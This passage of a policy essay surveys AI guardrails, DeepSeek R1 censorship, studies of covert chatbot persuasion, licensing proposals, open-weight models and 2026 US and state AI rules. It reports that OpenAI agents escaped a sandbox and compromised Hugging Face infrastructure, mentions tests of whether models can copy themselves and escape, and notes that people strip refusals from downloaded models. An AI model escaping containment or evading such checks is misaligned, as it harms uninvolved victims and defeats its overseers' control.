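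*Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) tested DeepSeek's R1 on 646 politically sensitive topics, nearly all in Chinese, through the company's online service in early 2025. Some requests produced only the error message "Content Exists Risk", which comes from a filter on DeepSeek's side that people avoid if they download the model. But R1 also often left out of its final answer sensitive material that had appeared in its written reasoning, which is harder to explain with a filter. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) summarizes work by Naseh and colleagues, who found that R1's refusals persisted across languages. They also found that the refusals passed to smaller models trained on R1's answers, which could not happen with a filter on a company's server.

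An ordinary user could easily miss all this. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) found that DeepSeek refused 2.5% of English prompts and 2.7% of Chinese ones between July and September 2025. The refusals clustered around subjects such as free speech in China and the persecution of intellectuals, so someone who used the model for programming might never see one.

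Western models have a milder version of the problem. Ball and Hackemann cite studies in which these models gave censored answers to questions in simplified Chinese, because so much of the available text in that script had already passed through state censorship.

Open weights give people a remedy, because anyone with enough skill and computing power can retrain the model. Perplexity, an American search company, released a version of R1 in February 2025 that it had retrained to answer the questions DeepSeek avoids. ChatGPT's users can't do that, and neither can most people who download a model, so they have to trust whoever did the retraining.

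### Whether a chatbot can steer opinion

Hidden bias would be far more dangerous if chatbots could quietly change people's minds. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested this with 3,160 people. For eight weeks, one group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. A second group used an ordinary chatbot, and a third used the ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation. The covert arguments moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, equivalent to 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no policy question, while the single open conversation moved it by 0.36, or 21 points.

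That is good evidence against the idea that a company can easily reshape its users' views in secret, but it isn't complete reassurance. The covert chatbot argued about one policy, and only when the user gave it an opening, while a real company could slant its chatbot's answers in the same direction on every subject for years. A one-point shift can decide a close election. The experiment also tested arguments, whereas Roemmele complained mostly about information that models withhold.

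AI is persuasive when people argue with it. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) compared it with champion debaters and professional canvassers. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) reports that, across nearly 20,000 conversations in that study, AI moved people's views about 5 points more than the experts did. Tadepalli found no evidence of similar effects outside such studies.

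Restrictions can protect independent thought. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a model told to argue for or against it. The models could strengthen belief as well as weaken it, and people who heard the case for the conspiracy trusted AI more afterwards. Telling the model to give only accurate information made that case much less persuasive, and GPT-5.2 almost always refused to make it. Roemmele's account of guardrails leaves out refusals that stop a program from deceiving its user.

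### Refusing dangerous help

The main argument for guardrails is about physical harm. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more state attorneys general followed on 14 October, according to Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026). They allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not, and that the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI says it has "industry-leading age-specific protections". These allegations are untested in court, but they show why it isn't enough to say, as Roemmele did, that a model's outputs are "just words coming out of a computer". Words that encourage a suicidal person can be dangerous even if they contain no information.

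Models without guardrails raise the same worry. WYSU reports that someone in a pro-ISIS chat room claimed to have used an "uncensored" model to research explosives for an attack on an American building. Samuel Hunter, a researcher at a government-backed counterterrorism centre, was particularly disturbed by the cheerful tone in which some altered models encouraged such plans. The evidence is anecdotal and likely to stay that way, because conversations with a model on a laptop are private, whether they concern a medical question or a bomb plot. Guardrails don't always prevent such uses, since people have also planned mass violence with popular chatbots.

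Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who develops software for removing refusals, told NPR that AI models are tools, and that a "very small set of entities" now decides what is acceptable. If only the powerful have unrestricted models, he said, they will keep their power forever. Ball and Hackemann describe, but don't endorse, a libertarian version of this reply: people can draft radical pamphlets in Word, and nobody expects Microsoft to check every document. Roemmele also compared chatbots to a word processor. But a word processor doesn't supply the words, so someone who types out instructions for a weapon must already know them. The free-speech reply is convincing when applied to Lenny Bruce and to vague rules against offence, but much weaker where a model would be helping to kill people who had no say in the matter.

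OpenAI's current Model Spec publicly describes how the company wants its models to behave. The version it published on 29 October 2026, in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, rests on five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimization, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Faithfulness is the foundation, and the models should ordinarily treat a user's instructions as the clearest sign of what that person wants. OpenAI also dropped much of its detailed guidance on style. This approach is closer to what Roemmele asked for in 2023 than the ChatGPT that kept telling him it was a language model. But OpenAI sets firm boundaries on how the models may serve their users, and Roemmele wanted the machine's owner to set those boundaries.

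## Licensing, safety laws and the open-source and techno-optimist opposition

Roemmele has made few dated statements about particular laws. In May 2023 he told Peterson that society needed to deal early with what happens to people's prompts, and that he wasn't sure many legislators were looking at this. He thought some of their ideas made sense, and mentioned a proposal to bar connecting AI directly to nuclear weapons. He also wanted a bill of digital rights. A few weeks later he wished would-be regulators "good luck". In these remarks he favours laws that give people rights over their own data and shows little faith in laws to control the technology. California's SB 1047 and New York's RAISE Act came after his long interviews, so his view of either law must largely be inferred.

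### Altman's licensing agency

*Transcript* (Hendrix, 2023) records Altman's three-part plan. A new agency would license any AI project above a certain level of capability. The government would set safety standards, including tests of whether a model could copy itself and escape onto the internet. Outside experts would audit models against those standards. *OpenAI’s Sam Altman Calls for AI Regulation in Senate Testimony* (Rowe, 2023) reports that the agency could be national or international and could "take that license away" from a company that broke the rules. Altman was less definite in his written *Testimony before the U.S. Senate* (Altman, 2023), which asked the government to consider licensing or registration.

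Under registration, the government only learns that a model exists, whereas licensing lets an official stop the developer before anyone is harmed. Understanding AI's *Congress shouldn't rush into regulating AI* contrasts Altman's plan with the European Union's proposal at the time, which dealt mainly with products that companies sell to consumers.

Deciding who needs a licence is the hard part. Altman told the senators that the amount of computing power used in training would be the easiest measure, but capability would be a better one. He suggested covering models that could manipulate people's beliefs or help create new biological agents. Josh Wallin of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2023) thought the plan was consistent with other experts' recommendations, but he still wanted to know which measurements would trigger the licence requirement and who would be liable once other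 people had modified an open model.

### How a licence could protect its holders

The regulatory capture argument starts with cost. If a licence required $5 million in lawyers, tests and audits, it would take 0.1% of a year's revenue from a company that brings in $5 billion, but all of it from a start-up that brings in $5 million. Americans for Prosperity's *Congress should not create Sam Altman’s regulatory moat for AI* makes this objection and adds that licensing would help China catch up.

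Developers who give their models away have even less to spend. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, quotes one who said people working from "dorm rooms and dining tables" could not comply. *Regulating Machine Learning Open-Source Software* gives the example of a non-profit that builds an image generator. The non-profit may need permits and audits before it can publish if the law regulates development, whereas under a law that regulates use, the person who makes an illegal image with the program is liable.

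The agency would also need staff who understand frontier models, and most such people work for the companies it would oversee. They could write standards that match what those companies already do. Dean Ball, a policy writer who worked on AI in the Trump White House in 2025, worries about this kind of regulatory capture, according to Wiblin. If small and open developers give up, people will have fewer models to run at home and will send more of their questions to the licensed companies' servers, which is Roemmele's concern.

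Altman responded after the hearing that "regulatory capture is bad," as the DP Tribune reports, and that models below a capability threshold should be left alone. That would have exempted nearly every developer in 2023. But open-weight models trail the best ones by months, so a threshold that only a few companies crossed one year would soon apply to them as well. An agency could raise the threshold as it learned which abilities were harmless, but it would have little to gain by doing so and would get the blame if something went wrong.

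Two years later Altman had changed his emphasis. Fortune (2025) reports that he returned to the Senate in May 2025 and warned against rules under which American AI would be "slowed down". thezvi, in *A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing*, calls this a pivot to opposing all meaningful regulation. The change suggests that OpenAI did not need licensing to protect its business, and that people should be careful about taking policy advice from a company whose advice changes so much.

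By 2026 critics were making the same accusation against Anthropic. In June its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the most powerful AI might come to resemble "weaponizable nuclear materials". The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* quotes this line and notes that such fears conveniently hurt his competitors. Fortune (2026) reports that David Sacks, a venture capitalist who has advised Trump on AI, accused Amodei of seeking regulatory capture.

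Anthropic's proposals were narrower than a ban on open models. The law firm Mishcon de Reya, in *Examining Anthropic's proposals for regulating open AI models* (2026), lists tighter chip export controls, action against large-scale copying of models, and compulsory safety tests for sufficiently powerful open models. The firm finds the company's fears about cyberattacks credible but also thinks that restricting access may favour large AI companies. If a company would profit from a rule, that is a reason to check its evidence, but the danger may still be real.

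### Markets, open models and defence

Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, made the best-known version of the capture argument in his June 2023 essay "Why AI Will Save the World". He compared AI's critics to the Baptists who supported Prohibition because they believed alcohol was ruining society, and the bootleggers who supported it because it made them rich. He cast chief executives who ask for licences as the bootleggers. His "Techno-Optimist Manifesto", published that October, claimed that slowing AI down would cost lives and that markets prevent monopolies.

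Andreessen has also claimed that officials in the Biden administration told him they would pick a few AI companies and shut out start-ups. Brian Chau, a campaigner against AI regulation, repeated the story in The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of EP 283*, but said not everyone had heard the same message. *The Little Tech Agenda for AI* (Perault and McCune, 2025), by two policy staff at Andreessen's firm, calls for rules on harmful uses of AI rather than on building it.

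Roemmele shares Andreessen's dislike of gatekeepers and much of his optimism, but they disagree about companies. Andreessen wrote that big AI companies should be free to build as fast as they can, so long as the government doesn't shield them from competition. Roemmele considers a company that stores people's private thoughts dangerous even if it has ten competitors, because all ten may do the same. His story about the investors who preferred a cloud subscription, if accurate, is a good argument against Andreessen on this point.

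Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist until late 2025, is closer to Roemmele on this point. In posts on X in October 2023, LeCun warned that if regulation killed open-source AI, a few companies in the United States and China would control most of what people read and see. Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, told a House committee in June 2023 that open models let outsiders examine AI and spread its economic benefits. Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the teaching and research group fast.ai, argued in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023) that safety rules that centralize power could undo the gains of the Enlightenment, a period Roemmele also evoked when he named a prompt after Diderot. But Howard supported regulating high-risk uses of AI, as the European Union was planning to do.

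Most of these advocates would be satisfied if many organizations could build on the same weights. That isn't enough for Roemmele, because a start-up that runs an open model on its own servers can read its customers' prompts just as OpenAI can.

*Open Shouldn't Mean Exempt* (Atkinson, 2025) rejects the claim that open models break up concentrated power. It argues that open developers should meet the same legal standards as closed ones, with a narrow exception for non-commercial research. *Untangling AI Openness* (Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, 2026) treats openness as a spectrum, which helps to explain the disagreement, since a company can publish weights but keep its training data, its best model and its data centres. The most important models for LeCun's side came from Meta, which could stop releasing them at any time.

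Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, takes the danger from AI more seriously than any of them. In his November 2023 essay "My techno-optimism", he proposed speeding up technologies that favour defence over attack and don't need a central authority. His examples included better ventilation against airborne disease, software that is mathematically proved free of certain bugs, and tools that help people spot scams. He called this approach "d/acc", for defensive or decentralized acceleration. He also reported that most respondents to his Twitter polls would rather delay advanced AI by a decade than let a single group monopolize it.

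Roemmele's amplifier fits well into Buterin's programme, since it is decentralized and is supposed to protect its owner. But in January 2025 Buterin also discussed an emergency measure under which industrial AI chips would need weekly authorization from international bodies. If AI became too dangerous, those bodies could cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for a year or two. Roemmele seems unlikely to accept that, even though the measure would apply to chips in data centres and not in laptops.

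Bruce Schneier, a security technologist, fears concentrated power as much as Roemmele does but has far more faith in democratic government. *Are We Ready to Be Governed by Artificial Intelligence?* (2025), published on his blog, Schneier on Security, argues that AI should "decentralize rather than concentrate power" and raises the risk of one Big Tech product becoming standard throughout the courts. Schneier has also called for public AI, models that governments or other public bodies build for the public's benefit. A group of Swiss public institutions released one such model, Apertus, in 2025, along with its weights, code and training data.

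Roemmele would object to a government hosting people's conversations, but he could run Apertus at home, where the Swiss state would never see his prompts. He would also no longer depend on weights that a technology giant chose to release for free. But a public body would still have decided what the model learned, and he distrusts governments in that role too.

### The case for safety laws

A company that finds a dangerous flaw in a cloud model can block the affected requests within hours, suspend the people exploiting it or switch the model off, but if it has published the weights, it can do none of this to the copies other people hold. It can release a safer version, but the people it most needs to stop have no reason to install it. Khawam (2026) starts from this loss of control in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*. People can also remove a downloaded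 model's refusals, and *AI Goes Off the Grid* (2025) points out that regulators cannot see what local models are doing.

A developer can't take back a model's weights after releasing them, but can still release them later if withholding them was a mistake. This is a strong reason to test a powerful model before publishing it, but a much weaker one for a small model that is no more dangerous than the thousands already online.

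Events in 2026 strengthened the case. OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the British government's AI Security Institute disclosed serious failures to contain AI agents, according to LawAI, a legal research institute. In July, OpenAI's agents escaped from a sandbox, a closed environment meant to isolate a program from other systems. They compromised the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that had argued for open models as a check on big laboratories.

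Roemmele could fairly reply that these failures happened at large, centralized companies, but they also show a gap in his remedy. A local AI keeps its owner's data away from OpenAI but does little to help a hospital or bank that someone else's agent has broken into, and those victims never agreed to take the risk. If well-funded security teams struggle to contain their own agents, hobbyists running equally capable ones will probably do worse, and no company could shut those agents down.

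One of the two main replies from defenders of open models is that more engineers can find and fix faults in a model they can download. Interconnects' *Banning Open Source AI Would Be A Mistake* makes this argument with the programmers' saying that "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow". It is only partly convincing, because nobody can read billions of weights line by line as programmers read source code, and finding a flaw doesn't remove it from copies already in use.

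The better reply is to make the targets harder to attack. The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) warns that efforts to keep advanced models from bad actors may divert money from repairing weak computer systems. It also warns that export controls and restricted releases could concentrate power in a few companies and American agencies. Buterin's position is similar, and the repairs would be worth making whatever happened to open models. However, they take years, and a model can be copied in an afternoon, long before they are finished.

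### State laws that spare the home user

The first American laws on frontier AI differ greatly from Altman's plan. California's SB 1047 would have made developers of very expensive models take precautions against catastrophes. Open-source developers feared being held liable for what other people did with their models' weights. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. Its successor, SB 53, has been in effect since January 2026 and requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. Ball opposed SB 1047 but supported SB 53 because new "reasoning models" had impressed him.

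New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It covers large frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). These developers must publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, and they face penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation. Illinois has gone further by requiring independent audits from 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

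These laws require companies to disclose what they are doing, but they don't create an agency that must approve models in advance. They also don't regulate home users. Under SB 53, a model is "frontier" only if its training took more than 10^26 calculations. Training is commonly estimated to take six calculations per parameter for each token of text, so a model with 8 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens needs about 6 × (8 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12), or 7.2 × 10^23, which is less than a hundredth of the threshold. A home user running the model on a laptop hasn't trained it anyway.

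The regulatory capture argument is weak here because a $500 million revenue test puts the cost on the largest companies and exempts developers working at home. The laws could still affect home users indirectly if a company like Meta decided that publishing a frontier model's weights was no longer worth the trouble.

The technology industry's preferred argument against state regulation of AI is that fifty states could pass fifty different laws. Schneier on Security's *Against the Federal Moratorium on State-Level Regulation of AI* (2025) answers that makers of cars, toys, food and drugs already cope with local rules, and that AI companies comply with much stricter European ones. A proposal in Congress that failed in the summer of 2025 would have overridden nearly all state laws aimed at AI without replacing them, according to LawAI's *AI Preemption and “Generally Applicable” Laws*.

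### What Washington did in 2026

The best evidence for Roemmele's side comes from the federal government's actions. In June 2026 Trump signed an executive order that asks companies to voluntarily give the government access to certain models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which came back on 1 July. In *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) calls the result de facto licensing.

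Two people told CNBC that in July the administration also began deciding which companies could use the newest frontier models (*The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, 2026). A White House official denied that the administration approves releases.

This is a worse form of control than the one Altman proposed. A licensing agency set up by Congress would normally publish its standards, and a company could challenge the agency in court if it broke them. Heath (2026), in *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State*, criticizes the order for relying on broad executive discretion and bypassing ordinary rulemaking. Olaizola Rosenblat (2026), in *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, thinks the order has the elements of a workable system but should have been compulsory. These criticisms are compatible, since a compulsory system with public rules would leave officials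 less room for favouritism.

Anyone with a model on their laptop could keep using it during the White House clampdown. Palazzolo reports in *Why Open-Source Models Are Benefitting From The White House Clampdown* that developers who had built apps on Anthropic's Fable 5 turned towards open models after losing access to it. A government had made a company withdraw its AI, which supports Roemmele's distrust of both companies and governments.

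On 4 August the White House showed leading AI companies its testing framework, which it did not intend to publish. Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026) reports that the framework left out American open-weight models and applied only to closed American models with the most advanced hacking abilities. Open models might still face review later if they made a breakthrough. This exemption fits his argument less well, since a government that wanted to control all AI would be unlikely to start by exempting the models it finds hardest to control.

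Large companies lobbied on both sides of this dispute, so the exemption was not simply a victory for small developers. Techdirt quotes a report that executives at Nvidia, Microsoft, Google and Meta feared that Anthropic and OpenAI would persuade the White House to tighten restrictions, and quietly assembled a case for open source. Some of these four companies publish open models, and others sell hardware to people who run them. Roemmele's preferred technology benefited from their lobbying.

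Chinese open models posed a separate problem, because many of the best free weights come from China. In July officials were considering procurement restrictions, security warnings and other ways to discourage American companies from using them, according to *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026). The Commerce Department had also looked at putting Chinese laboratories on its Entity List, which would have cut Americans off from their technology unless the government granted a licence. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that it had not done so by mid-October. The government was relying instead on procurement bans, technical defences against copying, and support for American competitors. In November the administration restricted remote access to advanced American chips and servers, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from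 indirect access* (2026). That could slow the training of future Chinese models, but it does not affect weights that people have already downloaded.

A broader law against publishing weights would have to survive court challenges. Thorlin (2026) argues in *The Supreme Court’s Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* that recent rulings leave the federal government little room to regulate open-weight models. Nobody yet knows whether the First Amendment protects weights as speech. Vagle (2026) recommends in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* that any licensing system include free-speech protections even before that question is settled.
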